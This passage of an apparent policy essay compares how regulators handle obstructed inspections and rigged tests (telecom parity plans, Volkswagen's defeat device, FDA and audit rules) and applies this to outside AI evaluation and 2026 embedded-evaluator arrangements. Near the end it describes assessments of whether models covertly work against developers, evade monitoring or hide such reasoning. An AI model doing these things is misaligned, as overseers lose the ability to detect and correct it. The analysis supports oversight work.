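The Michigan plan excused some failures for this reason, but it gave SBC no credit when competitors happened to get better service than SBC's own customers. In Wood and Sappington's simulations, a company could owe penalties even if it served competitors 30% better than its own customers on average. The simulations show that a fair company could owe a steady stream of penalties, so such a stream doesn't prove, as critics had claimed, that phone companies treated penalties as a cost of doing business.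 The simulations don't show that SBC was fair, however.

Averages can also hide discrimination. Competitors in New York complained that the plan combined too many measures, so good results could offset bad ones, and that it would not deter Bell Atlantic from singling out one company. The FCC didn't think these weaknesses would stop the plan from catching poor service. The second complaint also matters for AI evaluation, because a developer could serve outside evaluators well on average and still obstruct the one it fears most.

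### The lost orders

Bell Atlantic started selling long-distance service on 5 January 2000. Within weeks, competitors were complaining that it had lost their orders or never confirmed them. The FCC's *Order* (2000) gives the number of orders that competitors reported as having missing notices:

| Period | Orders |
|---|---|
| November 1999 | 33,000 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 |
| January 2000 | more than 86,000 |
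| 1–11 February 2000 | 48,000 |

These missing notices mattered because a competitor that billed a new customer before receiving the last notice risked charging someone Bell Atlantic was also billing.

The parity tests couldn't help because Bell Atlantic didn't send such notices to its own customers, so there was nothing to compare against. KPMG had tested the same ordering systems only months earlier, but that hadn't prevented the problem.

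The complaints had nearly doubled between November and December, before Bell Atlantic could sell long-distance calls. Overloaded systems are a plausible cause, although the timing looks suspicious. Channel Futures' *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y* reports that the company responded by adding capacity and writing new software to process up to 12,000 orders a day. The FCC settled the case without deciding whether Bell Atlantic had broken the law, and the company denied that it had.

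Under the settlement of March 2000, Bell Atlantic paid the Treasury $3 million and began reporting three new measures every week, backed by an executive's sworn statement. If their average stayed below 90%, it would owe $4 million after two weeks, $8 million more after a third and $12 million more after a fourth. It could avoid these payments if it stopped marketing long-distance service and enrolling new customers until its results recovered. Separately, Bell Atlantic (2000) announced $10 million in credits for its wholesale customers. FCC commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented. She wanted Bell Atlantic to have to justify keeping its right to sign up long-distance customers.

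Bell Atlantic could game the settlement's measures. It could count a complaint about a lost order as cleared once it had asked the competitor to send the order again. The FCC partly guarded against this by also tracking how often Bell Atlantic's systems rejected those repeat orders as duplicates. The penalties depended on the average of three measures, so two perfect scores could offset a 70% on the third. But to end the settlement early, Bell Atlantic had to score at least 90% on each measure.

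Bell Atlantic satisfied the consent decree within months. In June, the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Announces that Bell Atlantic Has Satisfied Consent Decree* (2000) reported "substantial improvements" and noted that New York's regulator had added the new standards to its own plan. The FCC's letter to the company, *Bell Atlantic-New York Consent Decree* (2000), bases the decision on reporting weeks three to seven. From the third week, the settlement required results only for competitors using the new ordering software, so the good scores don't show whether service also improved for competitors still on the old system.

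The settlement still probably worked faster than an ordinary lawsuit would have. It was possible because the competitors had counted their missing notices and the FCC could threaten a business that Bell Atlantic had spent years trying to enter.

### Openreach and the excuse for delay

Britain did more than measure service. In 2005, BT agreed with the regulator, Ofcom, to move its local network into a separate division, Openreach. Openreach had to sell the main network products to BT's own retail businesses and to rivals on the same terms and timescales, through the same systems and processes. This rule, called equivalence of inputs, is harder to evade than a comparison of averages because a fault in a shared ordering system also affects BT's retail businesses.

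Openreach, BT's network business, had to pay compensation if it installed certain high-speed business lines late. Its contracts let it extend the deadline in some circumstances by assuming the customer's consent, which was called "deemed consent". In March 2017 Ofcom found that Openreach had misused this provision in 2013 and 2014 by applying it retrospectively to reduce compensation to other phone companies. Ofcom fined BT £42 million, after a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling, and BT expected to pay the affected companies about £300 million.

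BT profited from an exception to the measure. It could apply the exception itself because it kept the records of why each installation was late. The New York plan had a similar weakness, because Bell Atlantic could ask the regulator to disregard results affected by "unusual" or "inappropriate" behaviour by competitors, a category the FCC itself considered vague. But the regulator decided on those requests, and had to do so before the payment was due.

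Openreach's installation times improved in later years. The improvement can't be attributed to the fine alone, because Ofcom had introduced minimum service standards for these lines in 2016, and BT agreed in 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company.

### Why electricity regulators turned to independent operators

American electricity regulators first relied on rules of conduct, but later came to doubt them. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which required utilities to carry other companies' power on the same terms as their own. A companion order required them to post their spare transmission capacity online and separate the staff who ran the grid from those who sold power.

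The weak point was the figure for spare capacity, which each utility calculated using its own assumptions about demand, faults and safety margins. A utility that wanted to keep a competitor off its lines could choose cautious assumptions and report that the lines were full, but an engineer worried about blackouts might report the same thing.

Utilities' competitors were still complaining of discrimination when FERC issued Order 2000, in the same week of December 1999 as Bell Atlantic's approval. FERC acknowledged in the order that it was hard to tell afterwards whether a utility had favoured its own business or applied its technical rules impartially. It also thought that suspicion alone was holding back competition, because companies hesitate to invest in a market if they think the grid's owner may work against them.

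FERC therefore encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional organisations that had no stake in selling power. The utilities would still own the lines, but the regional organisation would calculate the capacity and decide who could use it. These organisations now serve about two-thirds of American electricity customers, but joining was voluntary, and utilities in much of the Southeast and parts of the West still run their own grids. In 2007 FERC tightened the rules on how those utilities calculate capacity. Congress had given it the power in 2005 to impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

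It's hard to say how much independence improved service, because many regions introduced organised power markets at the same time. Independence also makes the grid and the power stations harder to coordinate than when one company runs both. Sappington's *On the Merits of Vertical Divestiture* (2006) showed that a complete split can still benefit consumers even if it loses large savings from coordination and prevents only limited sabotage. The result depends on how firms compete in the retail market and on where the savings arise.

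### Open banking in the EU

EU law gives licensed firms the right to access a customer's bank account, with the customer's permission, to display the balance or make a payment. Banks have little reason to help, since these firms compete with the banks' own apps. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets the technical rules, which have applied since September 2019. They include standards for the dedicated interface, an API that a bank can build for outside firms.

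Under Article 32, this interface must always be as available, as fast and as well supported as the bank's own online service for customers. Banks must publish quarterly figures for both services so that anyone can compare them. The interface also must not create "obstacles", such as unnecessary registrations or extra checks of the customer's consent.

Article 33 covers breakdowns. Outside firms may presume that the interface is down if five requests in a row each go unanswered for 30 seconds. This test takes a few minutes at most and doesn't require the bank's logs. The firms can then use the fallback, which is to reach the account through the website or app that the bank's customers use.

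A bank can win an exemption from providing the fallback if its interface works well, has been tested to outside firms' satisfaction and has been widely used for at least three months. If the bank then fails to meet the conditions for more than two weeks in a row, the national regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank must build the fallback within two months. This gives banks that would rather not maintain a second channel a reason to keep the first one working. National law governs fines.

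A bank's interface could meet the published measures but still lead customers through so many screens that they give up, even if it is available 99.9% of the time and answers instantly. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national regulators, listed practices it considered obstacles, including making customers type their full account number on the bank's page. An interface could also arguably pass the 30-second test by quickly returning an error message.

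In its 2023 review, the European Commission judged the results of open banking to be mixed, and outside firms were still complaining about poor interfaces. The Commission proposed a new regulation that lists banned obstacles. The proposal would also end banks' general duty to maintain a permanent fallback, though they would still have to offer an alternative during a breakdown. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the reform in November 2025.

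### A general ban on degrading service

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives businesses and users rights that the largest online platforms must honour, such as access to certain data. Article 13 forbids a platform from degrading the quality of its service to anyone who uses those rights, or making the rights unduly difficult to use. It also forbids a platform from undermining its main duties under the Act by any contractual, commercial or technical means, without trying to list every method.

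The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the platforms it covers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which helps outsiders who can't see their systems. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. But Article 13 sets no measure of quality and requires no regular statistics, so somebody still has to notice that the service got worse. The first fines under the Act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, concerned other duties.

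### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

New York's plan depended on large numbers of similar orders. AI evaluators send thousands of requests, so a test like Bell Atlantic's could compare their response times and error rates with those of other users. But the requests aren't independent. A single fault could ruin 2,000 of them in an afternoon, and those failures together would be closer to one piece of evidence.

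The other parts of access come in much smaller numbers. Suppose an evaluator asks the developer for five documents, and waiting times have a standard deviation of 4 days, as in the earlier example. Under the formula for z, the evaluator's average wait would have to be almost three days longer than that of the developer's own staff for the difference to be significant. That is more than half of the five days OpenAI agreed to for SecureBio's test of Astra.

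An unreleased model also has no paying customers whose service can be compared with the evaluators'. The developer's own testers are the closest match, but they do different work, and the developer holds the records of the service they received. In New York, adjusting for different kinds of orders was difficult even though the FCC had detailed data on both sides.

After a model's release, it would be easier to check whether evaluators get the same service as ordinary customers, but equal service could do little to protect them because of the problem that Sappington and Weisman identified. A developer could impose the same low rate limit on everyone. Most customers might never notice it, but an evaluator looking for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would be unable to complete much of the test.

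The phone companies' rivals were also numerous, well funded and willing to complain. Fifty-seven parties filed comments on Bell Atlantic's application, and AT&T and MCI WorldCom hired economists to dispute its figures. Few organisations test unreleased AI models, and most depend on the developer to invite them back. With so few testers, even anonymous statistics might reveal who had complained.

An independent operator would be harder to arrange for AI models than for electricity, because it would need a copy of the model's weights, which developers guard closely, and enough computing capacity to run them.

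Fixed limits are easier to adapt to AI evaluation than comparisons, because they work with few observations and without data on how the company serves anyone else. An evaluator could apply a rule like the banks' 30-second test from the first hour of access, using only its own records, but it would have to avoid counting a fast error message as an answer.

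## How do regulators deal with rigged tests and obstructed inspections?

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned their pollution controls fully on only during official tests. To expose this, someone had to measure the cars' emissions outside those tests. Parity rules like those in telecoms would not have exposed it, because every customer got the same car. Companies can also obstruct drug inspectors and financial auditors by delaying them, misleading them or withholding evidence.

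### How the software recognised the test

Before selling a car model in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the model meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx). In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company's software ran the car in a mode that met the NOx limit when it detected this pattern, and otherwise used a mode that made the emissions controls much less effective.

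In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the cars started in road mode, and added a check for steering wheel movement, because testers don't turn the wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

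Regulators couldn't have caught this by repeating the official test more carefully, because the cars would have detected the test again. But regulators had good reason to publish the test, since manufacturers need to know what standard they must meet, and results are comparable only if every car follows the same pattern.

### What the road tests found

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested two rented cars and one from a private owner, so no manufacturer had picked or prepared them. The report left out the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of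 emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens. They were a Jetta and a Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5.

The researchers drove the cars on five routes in California with portable instruments on board. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, against a US limit of 0.043. A dash means they reported no result.

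| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City streets, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| City streets, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |

The researchers measured the Jetta's emissions at 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat's at 5 to 20 times. The plea agreement gives a figure of about 40 times, which matches the Jetta's worst single run in San Diego. Yet both cars easily passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory.

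Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They started each route with a warm engine, which normally emits less NOx than a cold one. The Passat averaged six times the NOx limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, but its emissions fell below the limit when it cruised at a steady speed on flat roads.

The researchers suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving the fluid that helps break down NOx, but they didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They also warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions. This caution made sense because a high reading on one demanding route is weak evidence of a rigged test. The BMW stayed close to the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much in the hills. The Volkswagens were more suspicious because they far exceeded the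 limit on every route and then passed in the laboratory.

### From the discrepancy to the confession

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked together to find the cause, asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and testing cars themselves. Supervisors at Volkswagen decided to hide the software "while appearing to cooperate", in the words of the plea agreement. Their staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered fixes without revealing the real reason for the high readings. This went on for about 18 months.

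The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which would have kept them off the American market. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. Around that time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

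Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total is about $34,000 per car. Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor and test its cars with the type of portable instruments that had exposed it. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for test-rigging software to its checks in September 2015, a week after publicly accusing the company.

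### Europe's road tests

European officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, had been reporting the problem since 2012, and the Commission had been working on road tests since 2007. After the scandal, an inquiry by the European Parliament blamed weak test procedures and enforcement.

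According to DieselNet's technical guide *EU*, manufacturers began reporting results from the new road test in 2016, and from September 2017 new models had to meet a limit on the road as well as in the laboratory. The NOx limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the rules multiply it by an allowance for the road test. The allowance was initially 2.1, so a car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road and pass. It later fell to 1.43 (about 114 milligrams) and then to 1.10 (88 milligrams).

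*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* explains that the first allowance gave manufacturers time to adapt, while the later one covered the extra measurement error of portable instruments. That error turned out to be smaller than assumed. In 2021, the Joint Research Centre calculated that an allowance of 1.23 would be enough, rather than the 1.43 then in force. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the allowances in court and won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

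A road test counts only if the trip meets conditions on altitude, driving style and other matters, which manufacturers know in advance. They could still design a car that runs clean only under those conditions, but it would have to stay clean through much more varied driving than the laboratory test requires.

EU rules therefore also cover cars that customers already own. Manufacturers must show that a model stays within the limits for five years or 100,000 kilometres, and accredited outside laboratories can test this. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and a fifth of that minimum must cover emissions, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A country that registers two million vehicles a year would have to test 50 of them, ten for emissions. The sample is small, but manufacturers can't reliably predict which cars will be in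 it. The European Commission can also run tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*.

Later measurements suggest that the change worked. The Joint Research Centre found that cars approved under the road test emit substantially less NOx than earlier types. Its *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that no car failed the standard laboratory or road tests in the centre's 2023 checks, although one failed a durability test. But the Swedish Transport Agency's *In Service Conformity Report 2025* records some failures among cars already in use.

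The high emissions that the Joint Research Centre still found came from exceptions. Manufacturers may declare conditions under which a car reduces its pollution controls, for example to protect the engine. Some petrol cars emitted much more carbon monoxide under heavy load, and one diesel car emitted a lot of NOx at high altitude. National authorities had checked these exceptions and approved them in principle. Some may be too generous, but regulators can at least see and argue about declared exceptions.

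In a 2023 white paper, the ICCT analysed about 1,400 tests that government authorities had run under controlled conditions. NOx levels were "suspicious" in 85% of the tests on diesel cars built to the Euro 5 standard, and in 77% of those on Euro 6 diesels that predated the road test. The ICCT itself set the threshold for "suspicious", at a level it considers a sign of a likely illegal device, so these figures don't prove that each car had one.

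### The cost of proving intent

American law makes it easier to prove that a car has such a device. A manufacturer must disclose and justify every feature that changes the emissions controls in response to conditions such as temperature or speed. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving is generally a banned "defeat device" unless an exception applies, for example because the car needs the feature to prevent damage. Regulators don't have to show why the company installed it.

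England's High Court took a narrower view in July 2026, in a case covering about 1.6 million claims. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports the judge's ruling that a defeat device must have the intentional or impermissible purpose of making the emissions controls work differently when it detects the test. She rejected most of the main allegations but found banned devices in one Mercedes model and two Peugeot/Citroën models.

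The Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reports that the judge added that most of the sample cars would contain unlawful devices if her reading was wrong and the broader EU interpretation applied. For many of these cars, the outcome therefore depended on whether the claimants had to prove a purpose. Their lawyers were considering an appeal. Trying to prove a purpose was expensive. The trial covered only 20 sample vehicles but produced 10,000 pages of expert reports and a 300-page judgment, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026).

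### What counts as obstructing a drug inspection?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medicines for the American market. A July 2012 law treats a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if the factory's owner or operator "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or refuses to allow one. The FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself, which removes much of the benefit of hiding a bad factory. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

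The four verbs are vague, so Congress also told the FDA to define them. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) does this mostly through examples of situations that inspectors have met or expect to meet. It also gives explanations for such conduct that the agency might accept.

| Conduct | Example of obstruction | Explanation the FDA might accept |
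|---|---|---|
| Delaying | Leaving the investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents or staff | The investigator asked for so many records that staff need time to compile them |
| Denying | Sending staff home and telling the investigator that the factory isn't producing anything | The investigator arrived unannounced while the factory was closed for scheduled maintenance |
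| Limiting | Removing columns from a spreadsheet, or locking it so that the investigator can't search or sort the data | For access to sterile areas, the investigator must first put on protective clothing |
| Refusing | Not answering the investigator's calls although employees are clearly at work | None listed |

The examples let an investigator point to missing columns in a spreadsheet and ask the company for a reason. Without them, the company could argue that it had cooperated by letting the investigator in and handing over the spreadsheet. The agency doesn't need to know what the columns contained or why someone deleted them. The company, which is best placed to know of any innocent reason, has to give a reasonable explanation.

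The guidance also covers obstruction by inaction. A factory that ignores the FDA's attempts to schedule a visit may have refused an inspection, even if nobody said no. Under the guidance, a redaction is unreasonable if it hides something the FDA is entitled to inspect, and the law lists what the agency generally can't demand, such as pricing and most personnel data. The FDA and the company can therefore argue about whether the redacted information is on that list, which is easier to settle than whether the company was being secretive.

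The FDA's guidance isn't binding, so a court would apply the law itself, and many of the guidance's examples still contain the word "unreasonable". An inspector's wait in a conference room probably becomes unreasonable somewhere between thirty minutes and two days, but the FDA sets no limit.

In May 2013 the FDA put the drugmaker Wockhardt's plant at Waluj, India, on an import alert, which lets officials hold its products at the border. In July it sent the company a warning letter accusing it of repeatedly delaying and limiting an inspection. When an investigator asked about unlabelled vials, an employee began pouring their contents down a drain. The FDA didn't finish the first version of its guidance until October 2014, but a list of examples matters less for conduct this blatant than for a trimmed spreadsheet or an unanswered call.

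The FDA can't always use its strongest penalty. If a factory is one of the few that make an important medicine, a ban could hurt patients more than the company, and the FDA has exempted some drugs in short supply from import alerts.

Companies can also tidy up before a visit. The FDA usually doesn't announce routine inspections of drug factories in the US, but it has generally announced those abroad. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories. Other regulators keep staff on site, as American supervisors do at the largest banks.

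### When an auditor can't get the evidence

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. If something keeps the auditor from gathering the evidence needed for that opinion, the audit has a scope limitation. International auditing standards then give the auditor a choice that depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

- **Qualified opinion:** The possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts. The auditor approves the accounts "except for" that part. An example would be a single warehouse whose stock the auditor couldn't count.
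- **Disclaimer of opinion:** The possible errors are material and could affect the accounts as a whole, for example because the auditor couldn't see most of the bank records. The auditor declines to give any opinion.

If managers have restricted the audit, the auditor must first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor reports this to the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor should resign where practicable, and otherwise decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Under the American standard for listed companies, which is stricter, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion if the client has significantly limited the audit.

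None of this requires the auditor to prove bad faith. The auditor can reach the same opinion whether a flood destroyed the records or a manager hid them, because readers know equally little about the accounts in either case. No comparable rule exists for an AI evaluator who reports "no dangerous behaviour found" after rate limits cut a test short.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate or mislead its auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule under the act applies if the person "knew or should have known" that the conduct could have that result. An attempt violates the rule even if it doesn't deceive the auditor.

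An auditor's disclaimer puts pressure on an organization only if someone requires a clean opinion from it. The SEC doesn't accept annual accounts from listed companies if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of a scope limitation, so a company that blocks its auditor risks its listing. The US Department of Defense isn't listed, and Congress kept funding it even though its auditors disclaimed an opinion on its accounts every year from 2018 to 2024. Many of the gaps came from poor records and old computer systems, which the department couldn't have fixed quickly even under threat.

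### The threat of delisting

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which audited more than 200 such companies. Investors could read those companies' audited accounts even though the PCAOB couldn't fully check the audits.

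The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if the PCAOB couldn't fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row because of a foreign government's position. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it lacked full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong.

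In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that defined full access. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff would see complete, unredacted working papers and could interview anyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB reported that it had secured complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier determinations. Two weeks later, a new law shortened the deadline for future cases from three years to two.

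In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and in three of the four it inspected at PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB noted that such results are not unusual in a first inspection, but investors had been relying on audits like these for years.

The threat of delisting probably helped, since Chinese authorities had resisted for so long and gave way when the deadline was close. But they may have had other reasons to compromise, and we can't tell from the timing how much the threat mattered. Delisting would also have penalized companies and their shareholders, who had no power to let the inspectors in. And some companies were prepared to leave. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies announced that they would delist from New York voluntarily.

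### Where each approach falls short

Testing a product in ordinary use is hard to evade and doesn't require the company's cooperation. The road study cost less than a thousandth of one percent of what Volkswagen later paid. But the researchers could rent the cars only because Volkswagen had been selling them for years, and nobody can rent an AI model before its release. Conditions in ordinary use are also less controlled than in a laboratory, so regulators need a margin for error, and the company will lobby for a wide one. Europe's first margin let cars emit more than twice the limit.

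Defining obstruction in advance is inexpensive and works before a product is on sale. But because the definition allows certain excuses, companies have a reason to claim that whatever they want to hide protects the engine or is a record that takes time to find, and someone with technical knowledge has to check those claims. The definition also doesn't help inspectors notice obstruction. For example, an investigator who receives a spreadsheet with missing columns has to know that the columns should be there.

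Counting missing evidence against the company helps most when the inspector knows that something is missing but can't tell why. This approach is also the harshest on honest companies, which may lose an approval because of a fault or another party's refusal. Regulators can soften this by giving companies a chance to fix the problem, as auditors do when they ask managers to lift a restriction, but each extra chance gives a dishonest company more time.

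The approach fails if the regulator accepts the company's word in place of the missing evidence. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve Audi's larger diesel cars for 2016 until Audi confirmed that they didn't share the Volkswagens' problem. On 24 March Audi employees assured CARB that the cars didn't, although they had a defeat device too. CARB approved the cars the next day.

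## Does placing evaluators inside the company solve the problem?

Audi's assurance got past California's regulator partly because the regulator had nobody working alongside Audi's engineers who could check it. In autumn 2026, leading AI companies began offering outside evaluators this kind of position. These embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but do their job on the developer's premises or internal systems. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments mainly as tests of models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Evaluators who only test the model have to ask for any other information, and they can't ask for documents they don't know exist.

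### The pledges and the dispute over publishing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in a September essay that called on the industry to slow down. He said Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He also used the phrase "employee-like access".

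Both companies said that evaluators should be free to publish. Amodei wrote that they should report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But in an October article carried by The Indian Express, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies had been seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. The companies reportedly feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, and the talks included a proposal to have employees watch the embedded teams at work.

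Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

Reuters' account and the replies could both be largely true. A company with no right to approve a report can still remove much of its substance if most of the evidence is confidential. The negotiations were also moving quickly, and one of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already changed by 8 October.

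### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would instead show the material to evaluators, who would publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

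Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions.

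The press accounts disagree about three of those categories. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also from Reuters, lists similar categories as information Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture. Evaluators who have seen a model's design can take it into account even if Anthropic redacts it from the report. Without that knowledge, they may misjudge how well a safeguard will work.

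METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

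The top tier could prevent some of the degraded access that evaluators have had elsewhere. If METR's staff use the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, a fault will usually affect both, as faults in Openreach's shared ordering system also affected BT's own retail businesses. Anthropic could still slow down only METR's accounts, but METR's staff could notice this by comparing their access with that of the Anthropic employees they sit beside.

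### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. Each of the four has a separate assignment.

| Assessor | Assignment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
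| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
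| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts | Subject to redaction, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

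*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out four claims that a team of six from Apollo has four months to examine. The claims are that OpenAI's training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. How well Apollo can test the third claim depends heavily on what it receives. Behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors can reveal an attempt at subversion, but it can't alone rule one out, since the most worrying attempts would be those the monitors missed.

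OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can report evidence that may exist only in employees' memories.

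Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so the committee may be the only outside reader of those findings.

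### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In its announcement, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), chosen according to what each evaluation needs. That is reasonable for a defined project, but an employee can usually look into something that nobody planned for.

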